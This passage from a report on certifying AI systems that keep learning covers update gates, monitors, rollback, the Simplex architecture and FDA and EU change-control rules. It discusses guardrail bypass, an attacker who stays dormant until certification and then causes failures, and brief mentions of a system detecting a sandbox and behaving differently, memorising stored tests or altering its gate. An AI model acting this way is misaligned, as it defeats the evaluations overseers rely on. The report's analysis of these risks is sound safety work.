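Engineers can also certify a region of weights instead of a single set. In the two-weight model from the section on forgetting, a bicycle's score is *a* + *b*, and both weights start at 0.5. Suppose the certificate requires a score of at least 0.8. If every update must keep both weights between 0.4 and 0.6, the score cannot fall below 0.8, whatever data the model learns from. The restriction also limits learning. A cargo cycle's bicycle score equals *a* and should fall from 0.5 to 0, but it cannot fall below 0.4.

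*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) calculates such regions for real networks. The method gives each weight a permitted interval and works out the worst result any combination of permitted weights could produce on the old task. If a later update takes the weights outside the region, the software moves them back to the nearest permitted point.

The guarantee covers changes to the weights but assumes that the inputs and labels stay the same. It also needs a margin because the number of test examples is limited. With 3,000 examples and 95% confidence, that margin is 2.2 percentage points, far more than the camera's 0.1%. In deep networks, the worst-case calculation becomes so conservative that it can leave the early layers almost no room to change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, adding two classes at a time.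 It performed about as well as standard methods for reducing forgetting, most of which offer no such guarantee, but its average accuracy still declined as classes were added.

A limit on what the system may do can be easier to certify than a limit on its weights. Sun and colleagues consider an agent that may choose only from a fixed list of statistical analyses, each of which runs as fixed code. They test a hypothetical worst-case agent that makes a false claim whenever any analysis on the list would. The real agent always picks one of those analyses, so its error rate cannot be higher than the worst-case agent's. This remains true if the developer replaces the language model that chooses the analysis.

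A car could have a similar limit. A fixed program brakes whenever radar detects an obstacle within stopping distance, and the categories the camera learns can only make the car brake earlier. The program's certificate therefore stays valid as long as the radar still operates in the conditions it was tested in. The limit does not prevent needless braking, such as an emergency stop for the smear on the lens.

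### What the NIST proof covers

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, called for AI developers to keep monitoring and updating their security measures. It based this call on a mathematical proof by one of its scientists. Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 to guardrails, the rules and filters that block forbidden requests to a language model. The proof has four steps:

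1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding a harmless sentence.
2. Choose a number *n*. Only finitely many programs are *n* bits long or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt. For infinitely many forbidden prompts *x*, it is therefore true that every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits.
3. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of this for some *x*. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it found such an *x*, and output it.
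4. The search program consists of a fixed part and the number *n*, which takes only about log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits to store. If the fixed part has 10,000 bits and *n* is a million, the program has about 10,020 bits. It outputs *x* but is far shorter than *n*, which is a contradiction.

There are therefore true statements about forbidden prompts that no checker can prove. This does not establish that some harmful prompt will get past any set of guardrails, although Vassilev concludes that it does and NIST repeats the conclusion in its announcement. The unprovable statement is about the length of computer programs, which a filter does not need to know to block a prompt. For example, a filter that accepted only 100 approved prompts would stop every forbidden one, and the theorem would still hold.

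Such a filter would make a very poor chatbot. The practical advice has better support than the proof. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents almost always succeeded. Guardrails for open-ended language have to interpret ambiguous requests, and attackers keep finding new ways to disguise their requests.

The theorem concerns a fixed set of guardrails and applies equally to a model whose weights never change. The certificate fails because attackers change their inputs, so the system receives prompts unlike those in its tests. Following NIST's advice then creates a second need for new evidence, because each new guardrail changes the system that the evaluators approved.

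### What the limits of statistical assurance cover

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves a limit on testing when an attacker can interfere with a robot or an AI agent, for instance by altering the information its planner receives. Singh assumes that the attacker knows when the system has been certified and keeps access afterwards. Before certification, the attacker does nothing, so the system behaves exactly like one that nobody is attacking. In this setting, the authority cannot withdraw the certificate, and nobody inspects the system later.

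Under these conditions, no test before certification can detect the attacker. Let *v* be the failure rate during an attack and *p* the normal rate, and suppose a normal system receives its certificate with probability at least 1 − *γ*. Over *H* later uses, the attacker can cause an expected number of extra failures of at least

*H* × (*v* − *p*) × (1 − *γ*)

If a system has a 95% chance of being certified and fails in 50% of uses under attack but only 0.1% otherwise, an attack after certification would cause about 474 extra failures per 1,000 uses on average. A longer or stricter test before certification would not reduce this number unless fewer normal systems also passed. In a simulation of cooperating robots, an attacker who followed this plan made the robots plan movements that brought them too close together in 34 of 36 episodes after certification.

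This theorem is not about learning either, since it holds even when the model under test is completely frozen. It stops applying if the authority keeps monitoring the model and can withdraw the certificate. But part of its reasoning also applies to models that learn, because a test supports a claim about the period in which it took place, and engineers need a further reason to extend that claim to later use. For a frozen camera on familiar roads, the reason is that nothing relevant has changed. That reason doesn't apply to a camera that has learned since its test, even if nobody is attacking it.

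### Formal results about models that do change

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies a system that keeps proposing changes to its own weights. A gate scores each change and accepts those that look safe. Scrivens assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap, so no score separates them perfectly. Scrivens also requires the expected number of unsafe changes the gate ever accepts to stay finite. If the permitted risk per change shrinks fast enough, the expected number of useful changes the gate accepts is also finite, and the system eventually stops improving.

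The effect is severe long before that. If the average scores of safe and unsafe changes are one standard deviation apart, a gate that may accept only one in a million unsafe changes can accept only about 87 in a million safe ones. In three test systems, the measured separation was less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so the same limit would allow even fewer safe changes. The theorem does not apply to a gate that accepts a change only after proving it safe, as the certified regions of weights allow. Such a gate can keep accepting changes indefinitely, though it will reject many good ones it cannot prove safe.

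Testing every new version separately doesn't remove the risk. Sun and colleagues consider a series of *G* unacceptable versions, each with probability *η* of passing its test by luck. The probability that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − *η*)<sup>*G*</sup>

With a 5% chance each time, the probability that it happens at least once exceeds one half after 14 versions and reaches 99.4% after 100. At the pace Cursor described, 14 versions take about three days. Using the same stored tests every time is riskier, because a version could learn the right answer to each of them and fail on everything else.

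## How evidence can be kept current while a model learns

A certificate goes out of date when a model changes and nobody tests the result. A manufacturer can prevent this by freezing the model, but then the camera never learns to recognize cargo cycles. Alternatively, the manufacturer can test each change before it is used on the road or limit the harm an untested change can do.

### Learning in a copy

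In shadow learning, the car keeps driving with the approved version while a second copy of the model learns. The copy receives the same pictures and changes its own prototypes and encoder, but its answers never reach the brakes. From time to time, the manufacturer freezes the copy and puts it through an update gate, a set of tests it must pass before it replaces the approved version. If the replacement turns out to be faulty, the car can go back to the last good checkpoint, which is called rollback.

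In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran a small version of this arrangement with labelled pictures. They trained three copies of an image classifier with different step sizes, including the original step size as a control. They then compared the copy that did best on a development set with the original classifier on 25,000 random draws from a separate collection. The copy was right on 3,941 draws that the original classifier got wrong, and wrong on 954 that it got right, so the gate accepted the copy.

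In the second round, the best of three new copies scored 0.43 points higher on the development set. In the gate, it won on 401 draws and lost on 405, so the researchers kept the existing version. On a third set of pictures, not used in the decisions, the rejected copy and its parent both scored about 77.4%, compared with 65.4% for the original. This single run, with two decisions, shows that the procedure can work but is too small to show how often such a gate makes mistakes.

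A shadow copy's answers are never acted on, so running one doesn't show what those answers would have caused. If the copy would have braked for a plastic bag, the record doesn't show how the driver behind would have reacted. This limitation is greater for a chatbot or agent, because each answer affects what the user types next. A recorded conversation with the approved version soon differs from the one the new version would have had.

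### The arithmetic of repeated gates

As the previous section showed, a gate that rarely fails can still let a bad version through if a developer uses it often enough. At Composer's pace of one release every five hours, there are about 1,750 updates a year. Suppose that 1% of them are harmful and that the gate misses 5% of those. Both rates are invented. The expected number of harmful updates that pass in a year is

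1,750 × 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.9

The chance that at least one harmful update passes the gate in a year is about 58%. To bring that down to 5%, the developer would need a gate that misses about 0.3% of harmful updates. Releasing once a month would reduce the chance to 0.6% with the original gate, although each update may be more likely to be harmful because it combines a month of changes. If 1,000 cars learned separately at the five-hour pace, each with its own gate, about 880 harmful updates would pass each year in total.

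This calculation treats misses as independent, but real gates also miss some kinds of damage every time. For example, if the stored tests contain no pedestrians at night, the gate will miss every update that harms only the model's recognition of pedestrians at night.

### Why reusing one test set weakens the gate

Fresh labelled test data is expensive, so developers are tempted to reuse old data. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated this reuse, starting with the best possible model so that every change would make it worse. A simulated developer proposed 50 changes, and an approval gate tested each on the same 100 cases. The developer learned only whether each change had passed, and after a pass it pushed the model further in the same direction.

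In 75% of runs, the gate accepted at least one worse model. The researchers measured performance by the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The gate's results implied that this probability had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average. The developer had found changes that suited those 100 cases by chance.

Even yes-or-no answers reveal information that accumulates over many rounds. Because each proposal can depend on all the earlier answers, 50 rounds allow about 10<sup>15</sup> different tests. A standard correction divides the permitted error among all of them, which makes the gate reject many good updates. In a second simulation, with 15 proposals that were mostly improvements, the gate accepted two on average with this correction. With the best of the researchers' methods it accepted 5.5, partly because that method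 accounts for the similarity between successive versions of a model.

In the invented example, if reuse caused the gate to let through 20% of harmful updates instead of 5%, about 3.5 would pass each year instead of 0.9.

### What the new version should have to beat

A gate can accept a series of small losses that add up to a large one, a problem called bio-creep in drug trials. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated it for diagnostic software, using gates that tolerated a loss of up to five points on one measure if another improved. The table gives final sensitivity, the share of true cases that the software detects, for two kinds of proposal.

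| What the gate compares each proposal with | Proposals get steadily worse | Proposals improve, then rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| The last accepted version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every accepted version so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| Nothing (no updates allowed) | 78.8% | 69.7% |

Comparing each version with the certified one, as the previous section recommended, protects the original level of performance but not later improvements. This is why the gate that used this comparison did worse on the second kind of proposal. The gate that compared each version with every accepted version protected both, though in these simulations it also had a stricter limit on wrong approvals.

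None of these methods works well if conditions change too quickly. A camera update that passes in June, for example, may be the wrong one for January. In another simulation, where the current and proposed versions alternated in which was better, the strict gate finished with a sensitivity of 63.3%, against 77.3% for software that never changed. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that such gates control errors only if the data come from the same distribution throughout.

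### Spending a lifetime error budget

A developer can also make the gate stricter with each use. Wu, Yin and colleagues fix a total probability δ of ever accepting an update that is not an improvement. Test number *k* may then use only this share of it:

α<sub>*k*</sub> = δ / (*k*(*k* + 1))

These shares never add up to more than δ, however many tests there are. With δ = 5%, the first test has a 2.5% chance of accepting a useless or harmful update, and the second has a 0.83% chance. At Composer's pace, the 1,750th test comes a year later and has a chance of about 1.6 in 100 million.

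The stricter tests need more evidence. For one simple type of test, the researchers' formula requires about 203,000 labelled examples at the first test and 606,000 at the 1,750th to have an 80% chance of recognising a true one-point improvement. More efficient tests need fewer, but a developer who releases every five hours would still have to find new labelled examples for each release.

Wu, Yin and colleagues tried the budget on a program that adjusted the settings of a numerical calculation, in 2,000 runs of 40 proposals each. With a check of only eight examples, 76.5% of runs accepted at least one update that brought no improvement. No runs did so with the budgeted gate, which used about 8.9 times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5% test at every step did equally well with slightly fewer evaluations than the gate.

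The budget made more difference in simulations with noisier results, where it reduced the share of runs with a mistake from 3–4% to about 0.2%. But nearly all the mistakes it prevented were cases of accepting an update that had no effect, and the final models were worse because the gate rejected more good updates. The case for a lifetime budget is therefore strongest for very long series of updates, which these experiments did not test.

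The guarantee also covers only the chosen score, so an update could raise average accuracy but make the model worse at recognizing pedestrians. And it assumes that the model cannot alter the gate, the test data or the record of how much of the budget is left.

### Logs and what rollback can restore

Rollback works only if the manufacturer knows which version to restore. Wu, Yin and colleagues kept a record of each decision that included the model, its settings, the examples drawn for the test, the raw results and the outcome. They also stored a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if the weights do. By comparing hashes, they confirmed that the second round of training had started from the version the gate had accepted.

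A central developer has room to store such records. An encoder with 86 million weights takes up about 344 megabytes at four bytes per weight, so 1,750 checkpoints would fill about 600 gigabytes. A car that updated after every 64 frames would produce about 40,000 versions a day, which would fill about 14 terabytes. It could store the inputs instead and recompute the updates later, but the result might differ slightly. As the previous section showed, a model's answers can change even when the only difference is which questions the computer processes together.

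Each checkpoint of a discovery model must include both the encoder and the prototypes, because the two have to match. A complete log lets investigators establish which version was driving at the time of a crash, but it does not prevent the crash.

### Limiting the distance from the certified version

A manufacturer can limit how far the model may ever move from the certified version, instead of judging each update separately. The previous section described two ways to do this. One keeps the model's weights within a permitted region, which researchers have tested on handwritten digits. The other, the disagreement bound, measures distance by comparing the model's answers with the certified version's.

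A simple way to limit how far a model's weights drift from their certified values is to pull them back a little after each update. Suppose an update moves the weights by at most a distance *s*, and the software then moves them 1% of the way back. If the weights were a distance *d* from their certified values before the update, they are now at most 0.99 × (*d* + *s*) away. Since that distance starts at zero, it never exceeds 99*s* after the pull back, however many updates the model makes.

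This keeps the weights close but does not guarantee that the answers stay the same, because a small change in weights can sometimes change many answers. The permitted regions avoid that problem.

### A fixed core and a safe controller

Another option is to keep the certified part fixed and let a separate part learn, as in the design where the approved classifier examines every object first. The two parts must not share anything that changes. If the learning part adjusts an encoder that both use, the approved classifier will behave differently.

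*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing a contract for each part of a system that states what the part assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. When engineers replace a learned part, they would have to recheck only that part, provided the replacement meets the same contract. The paper is a research agenda and does not test the proposal on a changing system.

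The Simplex architecture applies the idea to control. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical machines and updating them while the machines ran. It has three components:

- a high-performance controller, which may be a learning model and has no safety guarantee
- a safe controller, which can do only simple things such as stop
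- a monitor, which decides when the safe controller must take over

For the car, the monitor could use radar, as in the previous section's example. At speed *v*, with a delay *t* before the brakes act and a deceleration *a*, the car needs a distance of

*vt* + *v*² / (2*a*)

to stop. At 50 km/h, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 7 m/s², this is about 21 metres. The safe controller must brake before a stationary obstacle is closer than that. On a wet road with a deceleration of 4 m/s², the distance is 31 metres, so a monitor set for dry roads would switch too late.

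*Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024) applies the architecture to a controller that learns by trial and error in a real machine. A fixed, verified "teacher" takes over when the learning "student" becomes unsafe and corrects what the student learns. The design is meant to keep the machine safe at every stage, even if the student never masters its task.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues distinguish this kind of switching from shielding, which blocks or alters single actions but leaves the learning controller in charge. Both methods depend on what the monitor can detect. If a pedestrian is missing from the system's description of the scene, the monitor can reach the wrong conclusion even if its logic is correct, which is a strong argument for giving it a separate sensor. Both methods also need an action that is known to be safe. For a car, stopping is usually safe, though not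 on a level crossing. A chatbot can refuse to answer, but no simple formula determines when it should.

### Estimating errors without labels

A monitor can also detect rising error rates. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) presents one for models that update themselves from unlabelled pictures. It raises an alarm when the model's average error since release is clearly more than five points above the released model's error.

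Since nobody labels the new pictures, the monitor uses the model's uncertainty as a substitute. It counts a picture as suspect if the uncertainty is above a threshold. For simple right-or-wrong scoring, the estimate is approximately

error rate ≥ (share of pictures now suspect) − (share that were suspect but correct at release)

If 30% of pictures are now suspect, and 4% were suspect but correct at release, the error rate is at least about 26%. The software subtracts an allowance for chance from that figure. After each update, it resets the threshold using 1,000 labelled pictures from before release, because some updates make a model more confident about everything.

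The researchers tested the monitor with four adaptation methods. When they added severe noise to the pictures, it raised an alarm in fewer than 25 steps for all four. It raised no false alarms on unchanged pictures. In a separate test, the researchers made a model collapse until it gave every picture the same label, and the monitor detected the collapse. The monitor failed at first on methods that adjust only the final layer, but it worked better when the researchers replaced uncertainty with distance to the nearest prototype.

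The estimate holds only if correct answers marked as suspect have not become much more common since release, and checking that requires labels. The formal guarantee limits false alarms (to 20% in these tests), but the monitor may still miss a failure. In the drifting-prototype example, neither substitute would have marked the misclassified cargo cycles as suspect.

Averaging errors since release also delays the alarm. Suppose a model has a 10% error rate for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 40%. Even with perfect labels, the average would take another 200 steps to pass 15%. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that such delays may be too long where late detection is harmful. A tolerance of five percentage points would also be far too wide for the camera.

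### Forecasting where a model is heading

The monitors described so far react after the model has changed. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose studying the learning process so that evaluators can predict what a system may become. They aim to map the abilities and tendencies a system could develop, including how likely each is, and to forecast how a particular deployed copy will change. The map matters more for ordinary use, and the forecast matters more when someone may be steering the system on purpose.

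The work would start in a sandbox, a controlled environment where mistakes do no harm:

1. Evaluators start many copies of the system and give each a different history. The inputs can follow a script, come from simulated users who react to the system's answers, or depend on what the system chooses to do next.
2. Each copy learns as it would in use. Its feedback can come from fixed rules, from real or simulated people, or from its own review of its work.
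3. At regular intervals, the evaluators switch learning off, test the copy's abilities and tendencies, and switch learning on again.
4. They use the results to train a forecasting monitor. Each training example combines the state of a copy, the inputs it received next and its later test scores.
5. After release, the monitor takes the state of a deployed copy and its upcoming inputs, and forecasts how the copy will behave. It also estimates how uncertain the forecast is.

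In the drifting-prototype example, after the camera had learned from ten batches of cargo cycles, a good monitor would forecast that six more batches would make it stop recognizing some bicycles. The manufacturer could then pause learning before that happened.

Pacchiardi and colleagues have not built the sandbox or the monitor. The closest work they cite is a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as information builds up within a conversation. They also warn that a system might detect the sandbox and behave differently there.

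#### Two obstacles

The first obstacle is sensitivity to small differences. In a chaotic system such as the weather, two almost identical starting points lead to very different results. Suppose the difference between a sandbox copy and a real one doubled every ten updates. A difference of one part in a million would grow about a millionfold in 200 updates. Measuring the starting state twice as precisely would extend the forecast by only ten updates.

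The second is that a learning system may have several stable end states, called attractors. Every copy in the sandbox might settle into a harmless attractor while an unusual history leads a deployed copy to a different one. If 300 sandbox histories all end well, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar histories that end badly is 1%. Among 100,000 cars, that allows up to 1,000 bad outcomes. The bound would not cover an attacker's inputs, because they would not be similar to the sandbox histories.

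Both obstacles are easier to find than to rule out. One pair of diverging copies demonstrates sensitivity, and one history that ends somewhere new reveals another end state. To rule them out, evaluators would need to know about every state the system could reach. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it plausible that current systems are chaotic, but do not claim that they are. They want evaluators to find out by testing today's chatbots and agents.

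#### Designing systems that are easier to forecast

They also want developers to choose learning methods that avoid these obstacles, and suggest four directions. The first is a contractive update rule, which makes two copies of a model more alike whenever they receive the same input. A moving average comes close to this. If each update moves a prototype 3.6% of the way towards the new pictures, two copies that receive the same pictures lose over 97% of their initial difference in 100 updates, provided they assign the pictures to the same category. Both copies would still drift towards the cargo cycles, so contraction makes a model more predictable but not more accurate.

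The second direction concerns systems with goals of their own. A system that seeks novelty is harder to predict but reaches more of its possible states during testing. One that avoids surprise is steadier but may settle into a state that is hard to leave. The third is to limit the system's accumulated experience to what the monitor can reliably forecast. The last is to add a circuit-breaker that pauses or reverses learning when forecasts become unreliable or the system approaches an unknown end state.

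#### The objections they answer

Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that every general-purpose learning system may be unable to avoid the two obstacles, as some critics may argue, but they say only experiments can settle the question. Others may object that thorough testing is already impossible because users build new agents around existing models. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that the necessary testing includes studying how such agents change.

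Output filters can block plainly harmful text, but they may not be enough on their own because they may miss new abilities or detect them too late. Monitors tuned to the released version can also misjudge a system that has changed since.

Developers arguably already explore what a model might become when they train it further and attack it before release. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that the aim is similar, but say that current practice ignores the particular experiences of each deployed copy.

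The last alternative is to test the system after every learning step. Researchers do this with models that learn a series of defined tasks, but they consider it impossible for a general-purpose system that learns separately for each user. That objection is much weaker for the road camera, which has a short list of approved categories. After each update, its manufacturer could run thousands of labelled examples of pedestrians and bicycles through a copy of the system, without forecasting anything.

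### Revising the safety argument and the permissions

New test results are useful only if somebody works out which parts of the certificate they affect. An assurance case is a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence and assumptions. In October 2026, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues proposed continuous assurance cases, which engineers would revise as they collect evidence from the system in use.

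A change in the inputs might leave the car safe but invalidate the tests that set a monitor's threshold, so engineers would have to repeat those tests. A new component that meets the old contract would need only a local check, but if the meaning of its output changed, several claims could fail at once. A new cargo-cycle prototype for the camera would put the claim about bicycles in doubt but leave a separate claim about radar braking intact. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues say researchers still need to develop rules for such revisions.

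*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, November 2026) proposes tying an agent's permissions directly to evidence. The owner sets a maximum level of permission. Software then works out how much of it the current evidence supports, and repeats the calculation after any relevant change, including learning. Even genuine evidence may not apply, for instance if it comes from tests of an earlier version. An agent would therefore not automatically keep its permissions after learning something, though new tests could restore them.

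Each set of permissions has a number. Suppose a trading agent queues an order under set 41, and new evidence then lowers its trading limit and creates set 42. The software at the end of the queue rejects the old order, even though it was valid when the agent placed it. Shajari tested such cases with a simulated broker and makes no claim about other fields. The method works only if someone has recorded which permissions depend on which evidence, and if the software detects that the agent has changed.

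*ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal from the company Wybe Labs, ties a robot's permissions to how it learns. On its autonomy scale from 0 to 5, a robot that is frozen or changes only through tested releases could reach level 4. A robot that learns on site could reach level 3, and one that learns from a whole fleet could reach only level 2 unless each site tests its updates. A robot that no longer meets its operating targets would automatically lose a level.

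To earn level 3 in a care home, a robot would need at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, which allows one intervention in 400 hours. Eide and Holt say that experiments have not validated these thresholds. Meeting them would be weak evidence even for a robot that never changed, because one intervention in 400 hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about 1.2 per 100 hours, nearly five times the limit. Showing that the true rate is below 0.25 would take about 1,900 hours with only one intervention, and a robot that learned on site would keep changing during those hours.

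## What regulators allow a certified system to change

In a regulated industry, the authorities decide whether passing the engineers' update gate is enough to put a new version into use. Most of their rules let a manufacturer change an approved system through planned and tested releases. Some also allow a system to change itself within limits that the manufacturer set before approval. None of these rules deals well with an unforeseen category, such as the road camera's group 14.

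### A plan approved along with the device

US medical device law has the most detailed procedure. A manufacturer normally has to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is slow for software that its developer could improve every few months. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA proposed an alternative in 2019, and Congress put it into law in 2022. The manufacturer lists future changes in a predetermined change control plan. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

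The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), divides the plan into a description of the changes, a method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises this August 2025 edition. The details here come from the December 2024 edition, which has the same three parts, rule on new submissions and six worked examples as that summary.

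One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious X-rays up the radiologist's queue. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model to detect more misplaced tubes, and to make the software work with more X-ray machines.

The description of changes would state the current sensitivity, the target sensitivity and the kinds of machine to be added. The FDA recommends including only a few changes, each specific enough to test. Every change must keep the device within its intended use.

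The second part, which the FDA calls the modification protocol, covers four subjects:

- how the manufacturer will collect data and keep the test data separate from the training data
- which parts of the model it will retrain, and when
- which tests the new version must pass, with the pass marks fixed in advance
- how it will release the update, inform users, monitor the results and, if necessary, go back to an earlier version

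The test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record it and leave the change out, as Baumhardt (2025) explains in *Small Change*.

The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, first alone and then combined with the others. It compares the changed device with the version that has none of the changes. As the previous section showed, comparing updates only with the latest version can let small losses add up.

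In the FDA's first scenario, the retrained model reaches its target and performs equally well on the new machines. The manufacturer updates the instructions, records the change and releases it without a new submission.

In the second, the manufacturer uses the same collection of X-rays to teach the model to recognise pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung. The model detects pneumothorax with the same sensitivity and specificity as misplaced tubes. Despite these results, the manufacturer still needs a new submission, because the plan did not include pneumothorax. This is very similar to adding cargo cycles to the road camera.

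### What fits in a plan

The FDA's other examples show how narrow the permission is.

| Device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Claiming to predict a crisis before it starts |
| Skin-lesion software | Running on more phones, if their cameras meet a minimum standard | Using a heat-sensing camera, or offering the software directly to patients |
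| Ventilator software | Retraining for patients with a particular condition at certain sites | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard |
| Shoulder ultrasound software | Retraining to detect abnormalities more accurately | Claiming better results for a particular group of children |

The patient monitor is the closest of these to a discovery model. The manufacturer retrained it as the plan allowed, then noticed that it could predict a patient's decline, which the old version could not. Nobody had planned this ability, so the plan contained no method for testing it. The manufacturer needs a new submission before it can advertise the device to predict decline.

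In the same example, the plan requires the new version to cause fewer false alarms and to keep its sensitivity within a fixed margin of the original device's. Suppose the original detected 90% of crises and the margin is two percentage points. The manufacturer must show with 95% confidence that the new version detects more than 88%. If it detects 1,800 of 2,000 crises in the test, the lower confidence bound is about 88.9%, so it passes. If it detects 360 of 400, also 90%, the smaller test gives a lower bound of about 87.5%, so it fails and the manufacturer cannot release the update.

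The FDA's guidance is not binding, but the agency would generally treat a device changed in breach of the manufacturer's plan as "adulterated and misbranded". The agency can respond with seizure or a court order.

### Automatic updates and different versions for different sites

The FDA's guidance covers changes that software makes automatically, which it also calls continuous learning. The plan must state whether people or software will make each change and how often, which can range from once a year or less to continuously during use.

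The FDA has not promised to accept such plans. It says that automatic changes add complexity and that it will consider the benefits and risks of each device. In a webinar on the agency's *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA staff suggested setting clear boundaries for automatic updates and strongly encouraged manufacturers to discuss them with the agency before applying. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that an authorised plan is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning".

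An automatic update would still have to follow the testing method in the plan. TALON, the discovery method that updates itself after every 64 pictures, has no test on labelled pictures between updates. A manufacturer could add one, or try to show that no update can push the model past a fixed limit. Showing that would need something like the certified regions of weights described earlier.

Plans can also allow different versions at different sites. The manufacturer must then explain which local conditions justify the change. In the ventilator example, the software recommends settings for a patient's breathing machine. The manufacturer retrains it for a group of patients on whom it previously had too little data, and releases the new version only to the sites where it applies.

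Local versions are harder to test because each site has fewer cases. In the patient-monitor calculation, 2,000 crises were enough to approve a model with 90% sensitivity, but 400 were not. A single hospital might take years to record 2,000 crises, and a model that learns continuously would have changed many times by then.

### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) counted them across three years of FDA authorisations. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers 2024 alone. The consultancy Innolitics published figures for 2025 in its *2025 Year in Review* and for the second quarter of 2026 in *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026).

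| Period | AI devices counted | With a plan | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | 794 | 43 | 5.4% | Dabek and colleagues |
| 2024 | 168 | 28 | 16.7% | *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* |
| 2025 | 295 | 30 | 10% | Innolitics |
| April–June 2026 | 86 | 12 | 14% | Innolitics |

These counts conflict. The figures for 2024 and 2025 add up to 58 plans, more than Dabek and colleagues found in 2023, 2024 and 2025 combined. The researchers must have used different definitions or records. By every count, at least five out of six devices had no plan.

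Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 72% of the plans in the three-year study listed all four elements the researchers looked for: the changes, the method, the impact assessment and a way of notifying users. The study looked at public reporting, so an element missing from the public record may still be in the confidential plan. But hospitals can read only the public record to learn how their devices may change. Dabek and colleagues call the low use of plans a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers are still unidentified.

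Having a plan also doesn't mean the device learns by itself. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that AI devices on the US market were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not adapt over time. *AEGIS*, which counts more than 1,500 authorised devices by June 2026, describes marketed devices as generally locked. Neither source identifies an authorised device that learns continuously.

Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a form of lung scarring, shows how a manufacturer uses a plan in practice. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to this locked device. The developers retrained and tested the model before changing the device, and kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. The developers also checked that it was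 not meaningfully worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act provides for systems that keep learning. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which include AI in many regulated products and in uses such as recruitment. A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market.

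Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose.

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to such a system and its performance are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, in the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that the changes must have been assessed at that time, and describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

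Article 15 also requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. The Act calls these feedback loops, and providers must take measures against any that remain. A model that trains on its own pseudo-labels has such a loop by design, as the drifting bicycle prototype showed. A provider could reduce the risk by keeping the prototypes of known categories fixed, or by having people check a sample of the labels.

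The Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026 to uses such as recruitment and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed linking these dates to the availability of standards and other compliance tools. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that this could delay full application until late 2027. The proposed delay would not change the definition of a substantial modification.

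### Could a provider plan for an unforeseen category?

If the feeding-tube software were a high-risk system in Europe and kept learning in hospitals, it might get better at finding misplaced tubes, within limits the provider has documented, or it might begin to report pneumothorax. The exception seems to fit the first change much better, because that change adapts how the software carries out an existing function, while reporting pneumothorax would be a new function.

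Even if the model has not yet learned to recognize pneumothorax, the provider could name it in the original documents and specify the tests the model must pass before reporting it. The authorities could then assess in advance how radiologists would respond and what error rate would be acceptable.

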